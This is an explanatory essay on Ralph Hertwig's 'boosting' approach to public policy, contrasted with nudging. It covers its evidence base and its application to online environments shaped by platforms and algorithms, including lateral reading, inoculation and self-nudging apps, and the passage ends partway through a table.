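# Ralph Hertwig on boosting human competence in choice environments shaped by algorithms and AI

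## What boosting is and how it differs from nudging

Boosting is an approach to public policy that uses findings from psychology to make people better at deciding for themselves. A boost builds a person's competence to make informed choices in line with their own goals, and the person can decline it. A short course that teaches patients to interpret a medical test result would be a boost. Psychologists and philosophers developed the idea as a counterpart to nudging, in which a policy maker changes how options appear so that people tend to choose differently.

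Ralph Hertwig, the psychologist most closely associated with boosting, directs the Center for Adaptive Rationality in Berlin and studies how people decide under uncertainty. The German Psychological Society awarded him the 2026 Wilhelm Wundt Medal, its highest scientific distinction, according to his employer, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (*Wilhelm Wundt Medal 2026 awarded to Ralph Hertwig*).

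### Two routes to the same behaviour

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They used the term "choice architecture" for how options are arranged and presented, for example through defaults, order or ease of access. They defined a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. People must also be able to avoid a nudge with little effort or expense. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option.

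In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, defined boosts as interventions that "target competences rather than immediate behavior". A boost may change how a person thinks, for instance by teaching a new decision rule, or change the environment, for instance by displaying a statistic more clearly. Its purpose must be transparent, since people need to understand a boost to accept or refuse it. The competence may be as narrow as bookkeeping or as broad as statistical literacy. Boosts differ from ordinary schooling in that they usually take minutes or hours and teach procedures more than facts. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff admit that a boost in a compulsory curriculum would be less voluntary.

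Their main illustration is retirement saving. In Save More Tomorrow, a programme that Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004, employees commit to raising their pension contributions with each future pay rise. The design relies on two weaknesses. People strongly prefer money now to money later, but less so when the sacrifice starts next year, so they agree more readily. Inertia then keeps them in the programme, and their savings grow even if they learn nothing about saving.

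Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff had no finished savings boost to compare with Save More Tomorrow, so they sketched one from two parts that other researchers had tested. The first is a set of rules of thumb. Drexler, Fischer and Schoar taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in two separate drawers, to move cash between them only with a written IOU, and to count the business drawer at the end of the month to find the profit. This training improved financial practices more than a standard accounting course did. The second part is practice in feeling connected to one's future self. In experiments by Hershfield and colleagues, people who interacted with digitally aged images of themselves became more willing to wait for a later reward. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff leave open the empirical question of whether such a boost would raise savings as much as Save More Tomorrow.

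To tell the two kinds of intervention apart, they propose looking at what happens when the intervention ends. If behaviour returns to its earlier state, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost, because people should keep a skill after the training stops. They concede that a nudge that acts on someone every day, such as a rearranged canteen, may leave a habit behind, and they say that such a nudge has turned into a boost. The test therefore classifies an intervention's effects better than its design. Nobody can apply it until the intervention is over, and it would misclassify a carefully built boost as a nudge if people soon forgot what they had learned.

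A boost also requires the person's attention and cooperation, whereas a default can work on someone who never notices it. Even an employee who knows about automatic enrolment may not see how it changes their behaviour, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff count as a loss of transparency. Because boosts require cooperation, they infer that boosts respect autonomy more than nudges that bypass reflection. But a course in saving probably doesn't reach the employee who is too busy or too indifferent to think about pensions, while automatic enrolment does.

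### The dispute about human error

Nudging and boosting rest on different views of how well people think. Nudging draws on the heuristics-and-biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. Heuristics are simple rules of thumb that ignore part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman held that they are usually effective but lead to systematic and predictable errors, and researchers have since compiled long lists of these. Thaler went further and wrote that "mental illusions should be considered the rule rather than the exception". Kahneman later described a fast, automatic mode of thought and a slow, deliberate mode that could correct the fast one's mistakes but is often too sluggish to do so. If this view is right, training people to think better is unlikely to work, and it makes more sense to change their surroundings.

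Hertwig belongs to a rival tradition, the study of ecological rationality, which examines why a decision strategy does better than others in a particular environment. It goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time and knowledge can still decide well if their methods fit their circumstances. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recalls in *The rationality wars* that he introduced the term "ecological rationality" because other schools had taken over Simon's phrase, "bounded rationality", and one of them used it to mean irrationality.

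In *Boosting*, a 2025 review of the field, Stefan Herzog and his Berlin colleague Hertwig explain how ignoring information can help. Methods that calculate the best choice are the right standard when someone knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. Otherwise, a complex model has to estimate many quantities from limited data, so it picks up accidents of the sample along with the real pattern and predicts new cases less accurately. A simple rule that ignores some of the information is less prone to this mistake.

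One of their examples is a decision tree of four yes-or-no questions for spotting banks in danger. The tree flags any bank whose leverage ratio, a measure of its capital against its total exposure, is below 4.1%, regardless of the other three answers. It flagged 82% of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, but also half of those that survived, which made it about as good as a more complex statistical model. The tree shows that good simple rules exist, which is useful to anyone who wants to teach them. But researchers built it with expert advice and statistical analysis, so it doesn't show that people find such rules unaided.

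Evidence about people's judgement depends heavily on how experimenters test it. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) starts from two conflicting conclusions. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that people are decent intuitive statisticians, but seven years later Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion. Hertwig and Ana Sofia Morais pointed out in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that people had not suddenly become inept at experimental tasks.

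But the experiments had changed. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards had participants imagine two bags of poker chips, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. A coin toss selected a bag. Participants then saw 12 chips from it, one at a time, and after each chip they revised their estimate of the probability that it was the mostly red bag. At the end they learned which bag it was, and they repeated the procedure many times. Their estimates moved in the right direction but not far enough. Kahneman and Tversky turned the task into a short written description with a single answer, and concluded that people do not follow the rules of probability at all.

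Lejarraga and Hertwig coded 604 experiments from the two traditions and from later research. Their comparison of the founding studies gives the clearest contrast:

| Feature of the experiment | Studies in the 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants got feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Participants could practise | 40% | 7% |
| Objects such as chips or dice were physically present | 66% | 3% |
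| Median number of answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |
| Participants received incentives | 37% | 33% |

Most later research on these questions kept the written format. The change of method coincided with a change of verdict, but that does not establish that one caused the other, and the two groups reported their results so differently that Lejarraga and Hertwig could not compare accuracy directly. Experiments that vary how participants learn the statistics provide firmer evidence. In a study by Schulze and Hertwig, adults gave the correct probability in 18% of answers when they read the figures and in 79% when they learned them from experience. Armstrong and Spaniol gave 160 younger and older adults information about medical screening tests. Participants' errors were about five times as large when they received a written summary as when they saw a series of individual cases.

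People who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight in their choices, and even after plenty of practice, people still see past events as having been predictable. Patients also can't sample a few hundred cases before reading their own test results. Still, the experiments undercut the claim that people lack the ability to reason about probability. They also suggest that presenting information in a different form can bring out this ability, and several of the best-tested boosts do this.

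### Short-term and long-term boosts

Herzog and Hertwig work through a case from an outpatient clinic. Over the past year, 10% of walk-in patients have had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The chance of showing a set of symptoms that includes high fever and chills is 80% for a patient with sepsis and 10% for a patient without it. How likely is a new walk-in patient with these symptoms to have sepsis?

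The formal answer comes from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(sepsis | symptoms) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

Few people can do this in their heads, and many are tempted to answer 80%. The calculation is much easier with counts of patients. Of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of those 10 show the symptoms. Of the 90 without sepsis, 9 also show them. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis, or 47%. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They already reflect how uncommon sepsis is, so the reader does not have to remember to factor it in.

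A hospital that prints numbers as natural frequencies gives its readers a short-term boost, which helps at one time and place. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and colleagues, including Hertwig, found that natural frequencies improved the inferences of students, patients, doctors and lawyers without any instruction. The benefit ends when readers get a leaflet that uses percentages. A long-term boost leaves people with a skill they can use on their own elsewhere, in this case converting percentages into counts. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught this skill with a computer tutorial in under two hours, and three months later the participants did as well as they had right after training.

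A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio reports that 113 students were taught either the theorem or one of three methods based on tables and counts. All groups did equally well at first, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the others. They had retained the method less well, which matters because a long-term boost depends on retention.

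In 1995 a British drug-safety committee stated that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis. In absolute terms, the risk rose from about 1 to 2 cases per 7,000 women. Many women rejected the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. Including the absolute numbers in the committee's statement would have been a short-term boost. *Boosting good decisions*, a set of lecture slides by Hertwig, offers a rule that people can keep using: always ask for health statistics in absolute numbers.

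Short-term boosts are also hard to separate from nudges. Sunstein replied to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's early work that "some of the best nudges are boosts", and he classed warnings, reminders and nutrition labels as "educative nudges". Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that educative nudges and short-term boosts largely overlap, and they draw a sharp contrast only between long-term boosts and devices such as defaults. They still defend boosts as a separate category because boosts can help in more situations. No government controls how every drug company, doctor and patient group presents its figures, so a label helps only where someone has required one. A person who can convert the figures can also understand them where no label is required.

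### Self-nudging

Samuli Reijula and Hertwig (2022) proposed self-nudging, a kind of boost that uses the tools of nudging. People change their own choice environment to serve their own goals. Someone who wants to eat fewer sweets moves the chocolate out of sight. Someone who wants fewer interruptions switches off notifications, or installs an app that inserts a pause before a distracting site opens. People have to learn the principles behind these steps, namely that they tend to take what is within reach, stay with the default and give up when something takes a little effort. Herzog and Hertwig consider most of these principles intuitive and easy to teach.

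Keeping chocolate in the cupboard works by the same mechanism as placing fruit at eye level in the canteen, but people arrange it for themselves. As Hertwig puts it, "The Self-nudger is the choice architect." Because the person knows about the arrangement, chose its purpose and can undo it at any time, self-nudging answers the complaint that nudges work without people's knowledge. It also means policy makers don't have to guess what each citizen wants.

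Self-nudging only partly meets the test of persistence. If the chocolate returns to the table, the snacking may well resume, as one would expect of a nudge, but the person should still know how to put the chocolate away again. That knowledge is most useful in a kitchen or an office, where people control the layout. In a supermarket or a social media feed, a company has arranged most of the options, and the self-nudger can change only what the company allows.

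## Why Hertwig calls for competence where algorithms arrange people's choices

Hertwig's case for boosting depends on who designs the settings where people make choices. Nudges suit settings where a well-meaning authority controls how options are presented, such as a school canteen or a company pension plan. Herzog and Hertwig argue that companies now design much of what people see and choose from, especially online, and that people therefore need skills of their own.

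### Ultra-processed environments

The term "ultra-processed environments" refers to products and settings that companies engineer to exploit human psychology and physiology, usually for profit. "Ultra-processed" comes from nutrition research, where it describes industrial foods that are convenient, very profitable and hard to stop eating. Hertwig (2023), in *The citizen choice architect in an ultra-processed world*, used Pringles as his example. They contain so little potato that courts have had to rule on whether they count as potato chips. Their makers considered how the sound of the crunch affects how fresh they seem, and how the surface texture can make them taste saltier.

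Food also shows the limits of public nudges. Ultra-processed products supply an estimated 57.9% of the average American's calories. A public authority can put fruit at eye level in a canteen, but people consume most of these calories at home or in shops and restaurants, where the authority doesn't control the layout. Such foods can also change what people want. In a 2023 study by Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues, people who regularly ate a snack high in fat and sugar came to like low-fat food less, and their brains responded more strongly to tasty food. Herzog and Hertwig see this as a loss of autonomy. It is also a problem for boosting, because a boost is supposed to serve people's own goals, which a company may have helped to form.

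Hertwig is concerned about online "dark patterns", interface designs that coerce, steer or deceive users into decisions they did not intend. A shop may slip extra products into the basket, or a service may make signing up easy and cancelling hard. He is also concerned about AI-assisted systems that filter information differently for each person, which he thinks often amplify biases and reduce people's control without their noticing.

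*Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, traces the problem to advertising. Platforms earn more when users stay longer, so they rank posts by how well they hold attention. Because people attend most to negative, emotional and hostile content, the ranking favours it whatever its quality. Hertwig is one of the report's twelve authors, but not one of its two lead authors.

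Laws could change these designs, but Herzog and Hertwig expect them to come late, because industries lobby against them, some measures are controversial and online services change quickly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, has applied since 2024, according to the Joint Research Centre's announcement of *Fractured reality* (2026), and obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. It also bans dark patterns, yet Scharfbillig and colleagues report that these remain widespread. The European Commission has found that the "addictive design" of Instagram and Facebook breaches the act, but in July 2026 Hingle and Kamin's *Making the Case for Actionable Prosocial Design Research* still described this finding as recent and preliminary.

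Herzog and Hertwig conclude that boosts are "at least a first line of response". They do not think boosts are enough, since the commercial environment is too powerful for policy makers to rely on behaviour change alone. But they consider it negligent to leave people without the relevant skills in the meantime.

The conclusion holds only if competence can spread faster than regulation, and it may not. One person can learn to switch off notifications in a minute, but reaching a whole population takes schools, public agencies or popular apps, and governments would have to organise much of that too. A company can also redesign its menus and make a learned routine useless. General habits, such as checking who is behind a claim, should stay useful longer than knowledge of a particular settings page.

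### Active citizens and reasoned scrutiny

People would need competence in some situations even if every company behaved well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments expected people to understand exponential growth, interpret test results, find reliable information and turn their homes into workplaces. Changing the choice architecture could not have done all this for them. Herzog and Hertwig expect climate change and rapidly developing AI to require the same adaptability.

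They also take an ethical premise from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who holds that autonomous people must be able to subject their choices, goals, values and priorities to "reasoned scrutiny". A nudge generally neither requires nor encourages this scrutiny, while a boost does. People can meet Sen's condition without examining every choice. Someone who has thought about how much time to spend on a feed, and has set a timer accordingly, need not deliberate over every post.

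In *Beyond Nudging*, a podcast interview by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Hertwig said that the neglect of agency troubles him more than the charge that nudges work without people's awareness. By agency he means the ability to act on one's own desires and will. Many nudges depend on a weakness persisting. A default, for example, works best on people too inert to change it, so its designer has no reason to help them overcome their inertia.

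### When to boost and when to nudge

Herzog and Hertwig offer a short test for policy makers. Boosting can work only if the audience has both the cognitive ability and the motivation to develop the competence. For nudging they list six questions, and a single "yes" makes the use of a nudge questionable. For a social media feed, the answers come out roughly as follows:

| Question about nudging | Answer for a social media feed |
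|---|---|
| Is there uncertainty about people's goals? | Yes. The hours someone spends on a feed do not reveal whether they wanted to spend them there. |
| Do goals differ markedly between people, or conflict within one person? | Yes. One user wants news and another wants distraction, and the same user may want to keep scrolling and to go to bed. |
| Do nudges need to be invisible to be effective? | Not always. A platform can openly announce a reminder to take a break. |
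| Are there choice architects or governments that are not benevolent? | Yes. The platform profits from longer use, and a government might favour posts that suit it. |
| Can the private sector create toxic choice architectures? | Yes. Dark patterns are common even where the law forbids them. |
| Is the aim to foster lasting behaviour that carries over to other settings? | Yes, if people are to judge information well on any platform. No, if the aim is only to cut the use of one app. |

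Evidence on the value of social media supports the second answer. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite studies in which users demanded payment to quit social media alone, but were willing to pay for a shutdown that included their friends. Many seem to stay because everyone else does. A public nudger who looked only at their behaviour would misread what they want. A boost can't solve this problem either, because it teaches each person to manage only their own use.

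The test therefore counts against relying on nudges to fix feeds. But nudges fail it so easily that few anywhere would pass. People also have different goals in saving and eating, and companies can create toxic choice architectures in almost any market. Applied strictly, the test would cast doubt on automatic pension enrolment. A platform's bad motives also don't count against every nudge on that platform. If a regulator required companies to show the newest posts first unless users chose otherwise, the regulator would be the choice architect for that default. The six questions are more useful as a list of risks than as a rule for rejecting nudges.

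Boosting has its own problems on a feed. Most adults could learn to change their notification settings, so for the simplest boosts, motivation is a bigger problem than ability. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite an estimate that about 31% of social media use comes from habit formation with some features of addiction. The people with the strongest habits may find it hardest to act on what they learn about them. Self-nudging helps because people need motivation mainly when they set up the change, and can then rely partly on the new setting.

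### The dispute over how well nudges work

One argument for boosting is that nudges may be less effective than their reputation suggests. Herzog and Hertwig cite a meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues (2022), which pooled the results of earlier studies and found "no evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias". Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, so the average published effect is larger than the true one.

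But Herzog and Hertwig also describe the evidence for some forms of choice architecture as robust. Their example is a 2019 meta-analysis of defaults by Jachimowicz and colleagues, in a literature with no indications of publication bias. The two results are compatible, because an average across many kinds of nudge can be close to zero while one kind works well. A policy maker choosing a default should care more about the evidence on defaults than about the overall average.

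Even for defaults, the size of the effect depends on what researchers count. Hertwig calls defaults one of the most powerful nudges and gives organ donation as his example. Countries that register everyone as a donor unless they object have a far larger pool of potential donors than countries where people must sign up, but not everyone in that pool becomes a donor.

The strength of defaults makes Hertwig's worry about platforms more serious, because a platform chooses the default feed, the notification settings and whether the next video starts automatically. Commercial choice architecture can be dangerous even if most nudges are weak, because many of the devices that concern him are not nudges. A subscription that is hard to cancel fails Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge must be easy to avoid. A personalised feed determines which posts people see, rather than just rearranging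 a fixed set of options.

Weak results for nudges are not evidence that boosts work. Hertwig says researchers know too little about how long the effects of either last.

### Does boosting shift the blame?

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2022 that their field had helped industry avoid regulation. They distinguish the "i-frame", in which a social problem is a matter of individual behaviour, from the "s-frame", in which its causes lie in the system of rules and incentives. Companies prefer the i-frame because it draws attention away from what they sell. The fossil fuel lobby promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and credit card companies pushed for financial literacy lessons in schools. The second example is awkward for Hertwig because financial literacy is one of the competences he wants to boost.

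Hertwig accepted most of the criticism. In *The real cause of our complicity* (2023), he agreed that behavioural science had become complicit in blaming individuals, and added that Chater and Loewenstein had not held the field to account for its preoccupation with human irrationality and weakness. On this view, nudging and the industry's defence both rest on the premise that the problem lies in people's weaknesses. Herzog and Hertwig also say that boosts can make systemic measures work better. For instance, an incentive to save should reach more people if more of them understand it.

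This reply explains why boosting need not blame anyone, but it doesn't settle the political effects. Programmes that train individuals could reduce the pressure for regulation, even if their designers want both. The risk is real because, as Hertwig noted in his 2023 essay, majorities in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States already hold individuals responsible for obesity. Boosting could also increase the pressure for regulation, since people who learn to recognise dark patterns may become angrier about them. Researchers could test this by measuring support for regulation before and after a boost.

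### Who benefits from boosts?

A boost that demands time, concentration or schooling may be most helpful to people who already have plenty of each. Herzog and Hertwig call this a serious risk. In a press release on their review, *Boosting decision-making skills*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development warned that people from poorer backgrounds often have fewer resources to devote to demanding boosts.

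Hertwig's main answer is to make boosts easy. He often cites the Dutch Reach, in which drivers open the car door with the hand farther from it. This turns their upper body, so they are more likely to see an approaching cyclist. Anyone who can drive can learn it. Other boosts address a disadvantage directly. An app with bedtime stories about numbers lets parents who are anxious about mathematics practise it with their children. Hertwig reports a study in which children who regularly heard the stories were three months ahead in mathematics within a school year. Schunk and colleagues (2022) gave schoolchildren a short course in planning around obstacles, and the course reduced the gap between social groups in later enrolment in higher education. Such a course can reach children whose parents would never look for it, but it gives up some of the voluntariness that Hertwig values in boosts.

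Herzog and Hertwig add that nudges have a similar problem. Opting out of a default also takes knowledge and motivation, so people with less education or money may be more likely to end up with whatever someone else chose for them. This may help them if the default is a good pension plan, but a feed that a company has set up to maximize use does the most harm to people who never change the settings. Hertwig conceded in the podcast that he can't completely rule out that boosts increase inequality.

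### Is there a moral difference?

Sims and Müller (2019) deny that boosts and nudges differ morally. One reason to agree is that designers have influence in both cases. Someone has to decide which competence people should acquire, and a person who reads a well-presented statistic may not think about who chose the format. Short-term boosts and educative nudges also overlap, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept.

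Hertwig argues that boosts differ from nudges because they require people's cooperation. People who have learned a skill can also use it for purposes the teacher never intended, whereas a default only lets them opt out. This is a good defence of long-term boosts, but it does not make every nudge morally inferior.

Herzog and Hertwig welcome "nudge plus", which combines a nudge with a prompt to reflect. Banerjee and colleagues (2023) tested one with a hypothetical food delivery service. They invited participants to pledge to eat more sustainably, then preselected the most environmentally friendly order. This increased people's intention to choose sustainable food more than the other interventions in the experiment, including an ordinary default and labels. Herzog and Hertwig think nudge plus can bring nudging closer to Sen's standard. If they are right, the moral difference between interventions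 lies in whether they invite people to think, which some nudges do.

### From decision skills to the design of platforms

When Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguished nudging from boosting in 2017, they were mainly concerned with how people think and how policy could improve their thinking. In the 2023 essay, Hertwig turned to the power of companies and the limits of the state. He started from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits a state to use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Germany's Free Democratic Party had relied on a similar idea when it rejected a sugar tax, arguing that the state has no business in people's kitchens.

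Hertwig replied that industry already influences what people do in their kitchens, and that if companies cause serious harm in private life, a government that stays out leaves people unprotected. He therefore considers taxes and regulation legitimate, and thinks a state may be justified in making platforms remove false posts when the harm is discernible and significant. He also warned that such measures can backfire, for example if a sugar tax drives people to salty and fatty foods. He saw self-nudging as a complement in the private sphere, where people can, for example, set a trustworthy news site as their homepage without asking anyone.

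Hertwig still supports a mixture of this kind. In the 2025 review, he and Herzog call for combining regulation, education, boosting and changes to choice architecture, so they do not reject all nudges. In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) draw on the pandemic to argue for empowering people to meet global challenges.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Ralph Hertwig* page lists a 2026 commentary by Hertwig, Burton and Lorenz-Spreen, *Social tinkering in designed environments*. The title plays on Chater and Christiansen's *Social Tinkering* (2025), an article about how complex culture can emerge from the bottom up, and adds a reference to designed environments, a concern of Hertwig's since his essay.

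Hertwig's recent interviews deal more with democracy than with individual welfare. On a *Die Zeit* podcast in January 2026, he discussed whether the internet is destroying democracy. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Zerstört das Internet die Demokratie, Ralph Hertwig?* (2026), he said that digital media make information more accessible and encourage political participation, but that studies also link them to polarisation, distrust and hatred. He said these effects are hard to study because platforms reveal little about their algorithms. In the institute's magazine *Spotlight 2026*, he named the loss of a shared reality as one of the greatest threats to democracies. The institute reports that he has also argued that platforms undermine young people's self-regulation, and that schools should respond with clear guidelines and targeted support.

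*Fractured Reality* takes the systemic approach furthest. In an announcement, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2026) credits Hertwig, Anastasia Kozyreva and Lorenz-Spreen with a substantial contribution, but the recommendations come from all twelve authors. They propose taxing digital advertising, letting users choose among competing recommendation algorithms and building European platforms that do not make their money from attention. They judge that training reliably helps people tell good information from bad, but only modestly. They expect the attention-based business model to have a far larger effect than training, fact-checking or content moderation.

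They still see a role for self-nudging and want the law to support it. The EU could require platforms to provide free, clearly visible tools that help people manage their own use, such as a pause before an app opens. Users would decide for themselves how to use these tools, but would no longer depend on platforms choosing to offer them.

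## Training people for feeds, search results and targeted advertising

Herzog and Hertwig advise policy makers to start from a problem, not a favourite technique, when designing a boost. The policy maker first describes the problem precisely, for example that harmful false claims spread quickly online, and then looks for its causes, which usually include weak regulation, commercial incentives and individual behaviour. The policy maker next asks which competence would help people cope and searches existing research for an intervention that builds it, developing a new boost only if nothing suitable exists. For false claims, the competence might be judging quickly whether a source is reliable, and the intervention might be a lesson in how professional fact-checkers do this.

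Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020) had already applied similar reasoning to the online world in *Citizens Versus the Internet*. They described four challenges: manipulative interfaces, algorithms that filter what each person sees, false or misleading information, and constant distraction. In response, they proposed four "cognitive tools": self-nudging, deliberate ignorance, simple decision aids and inoculation against manipulation.

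They distinguished boosts from "technocognition", in which a platform builds psychological insights into its own design. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK, for instance, made readers pass a short comprehension quiz before they could comment on an article. Such a quiz may calm a discussion, but only on sites whose owners want it, whereas users can take a boost with them from site to site.

Four boosts that researchers have tested fit the procedure as follows:

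| Challenge | Competence | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that interrupt people and absorb their time | Choosing what to ignore | A pause that users impose on themselves |
| Advertisements that exploit a person's character | Noticing when an advertisement plays on one's own traits | A short personality questionnaire |
| Unfamiliar websites | Judging whether a source is reliable | Training in lateral reading |
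| Misleading arguments | Recognising manipulation techniques | Inoculation videos |

Herzog and Hertwig also say that researchers should follow people long enough to see whether the effects last, compare boosts with nudges in the same trial, and test boosts outside the laboratory. Researchers should measure competence as well as behaviour, since behaviour can improve without anyone having learned anything. Herzog and Hertwig say that very few studies have examined long-term effects and that few have shown effects in the field.

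### Friction and critical ignoring

Critical ignoring means deliberately choosing what to ignore so that limited attention goes to good information. It is hard on social media because rewards such as likes and messages arrive unpredictably, so people keep checking, much as gamblers keep playing a slot machine. Kozyreva and colleagues cite studies in which the typical student could not stay on a task for more than three to five minutes without checking messages or browsing the web.

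The app one sec supports critical ignoring through self-nudging. Users choose the apps and websites they want to use less. Whenever they try to open one of these, one sec makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they want to continue. Herzog and Hertwig report that after six weeks this pause had reduced openings of the chosen apps by 57%, and that users were more satisfied with their social media use.

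This is a large effect on real behaviour, and it shows that the friction kept working. But the pause was still in place after six weeks, so the figure can't show whether users had learned to do without it. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes a field study of one sec that compared users with themselves. Such a comparison can overstate an app's effect, because people tend to install this kind of app just when they have resolved to cut down.

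A randomised trial of another self-nudging app, Wellspent, avoids this problem. Users set time limits for the apps they find most troublesome and see a full-screen prompt to stop when they reach the limit. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes*, people with the app spent less time on their most problematic social media apps than people in the control group. Their confidence that they could control their own use (self-efficacy) did not improve significantly. The reduction therefore seems to have come mostly from the app's limits and prompts. This is still useful for people who want to use their phones less, but it is weak evidence that they gained a new competence.

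### Recognising targeting and manipulation

Microtargeting means fitting a message to the psychological characteristics of its audience. An advertiser might show a lively party to extraverts and a quiet evening to introverts. Herzog and Hertwig describe a 2021 study by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues in which people answered eight questions about how extraverted they were, either with or without feedback on their answers. Both versions made people better at telling whether an advertisement targeted their own personality type.

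A few minutes of self-reflection helped people detect something that advertisers normally hide. But the exercise focused on a single trait, and companies can also target people by age, location or browsing history. Someone who recognises a targeted advertisement may still buy the product. For a long-term boost, people would have to start asking, unprompted, why they are seeing a particular advertisement.

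Inoculation takes its name from vaccination. People receive a warning that someone may try to mislead them, then see a weakened example of the technique. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) used short videos to explain five techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, scapegoating, personal attacks and false dichotomies. A false dichotomy presents two options as if there were no others. For example, a post might claim that a country must either close its borders or abolish them.

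Herzog and Hertwig report that the videos made people better at recognising manipulation and more confident that they could do so. People also became better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content and at deciding what to share. The researchers found benefits in controlled experiments and also outside the laboratory, on YouTube. Because the videos teach about techniques rather than a single topic, viewers can apply the lesson to claims that nobody has checked yet. However, manipulation techniques are an imperfect guide to truth, since an honest charity may use emotional language and a false claim may be calmly worded.

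### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means judging an unfamiliar source by leaving it and checking what other sources say about it. Many people instead stay on the page and look for signs of quality, such as a web address ending in ".org", which are easy to fake. Even accurate labels may not help much. Kozyreva and colleagues cite research in which highlighting an article's publisher did not make people better at telling accurate content from inaccurate content.

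A lateral reader opens a new tab and searches for the organisation behind a page to find out who runs it and what others think of it. The reader decides whether the page deserves attention only after this check. Lateral reading is therefore also a way to practise critical ignoring.

Researchers can directly observe whether people have learned this skill. *Lateral reading* (2021) describes college students who learned it in an online course. Before the course, 3 of 87 students read laterally, and afterwards 67 did. This is a big change in competence, but the test doesn't show whether students read laterally when they come across a dubious page at home. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a stricter study, in which researchers randomly assigned classes across an urban school district to lessons in lateral reading or to a comparison group. Students who had the lessons became significantly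 better at judging the credibility of online content.

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 controlled experiments on four ways of teaching people to assess sources. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people if scores follow a bell curve. Lateral reading had the largest effect of the four. But the results varied widely. The effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.33 and 1.17, so a school that introduces such a programme can't be sure it will help.

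### A national trial of two search strategies

Students in a course have a teacher and usually a reason to pay attention. In *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), Oswald, Kozyreva and colleagues, including Herzog and Hertwig, tested whether similar training works for the general public. They randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany to one of two interventions or a control group.

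One intervention taught people to use lateral reading to distinguish trustworthy from untrustworthy news outlets. The other taught them to search online for a specific claim to judge whether it was credible. The main outcome was discernment, or how well people tell good information from bad. Discernment is a better measure than distrust of false news alone, because people can become more suspicious of true reports as well as false ones, as *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* found among American adults.

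Both interventions produced small improvements in discernment, though some were too small to distinguish from zero. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while online search raised trust in trustworthy ones. The first effect is more useful for someone who believes every website, and the second for someone who has stopped believing the news. Oswald and colleagues found no evidence that either intervention backfired.

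Behavioural measures suggested that people in both intervention groups also searched for more information. If so, they did what the training taught them, but their judgements improved only a little. Perhaps they searched carelessly, or the search results did not help much.

Five experiments in *Do Your Own Research*, by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. People who searched online to check false news became more likely to believe it. Searching for the wording of a false story can easily lead to other pages that repeat it. This finding is compatible with the German trial, because people there learned a strategy for searching, whereas here they were only encouraged to search. Advice to "look it up" is therefore a boost only if people also learn how to choose among the results.

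Two weeks later, the differences between the intervention groups and the control group were no longer statistically significant. Discernment had improved in all the groups, including the control group, so the trained participants had not necessarily forgotten what they learned. The untrained participants may have caught up because answering the questions the first time gave them practice or made them pay more attention to sources. The follow-up therefore doesn't show whether the training had a lasting benefit.

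An exploratory analysis found that supporters of populist radical-right parties had the lowest discernment before the interventions. Exploratory results are less reliable than those of planned tests, and this one does not measure how much people learned.

### Boosts and nudges against false news

Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing*, studied what people share, as opposed to what they believe. They made the direct comparison that Herzog and Hertwig had called for. Hertwig is the last of the paper's seven authors. The experiment compared four interventions:

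| Intervention | How it works | Effect on the quality of shared news |
|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | Mark doubtful news items | Substantial |
| Media literacy tips | Give brief advice on spotting false news | Substantial |
| Social norm cues | Point to what other people do or approve of | Comparatively modest |
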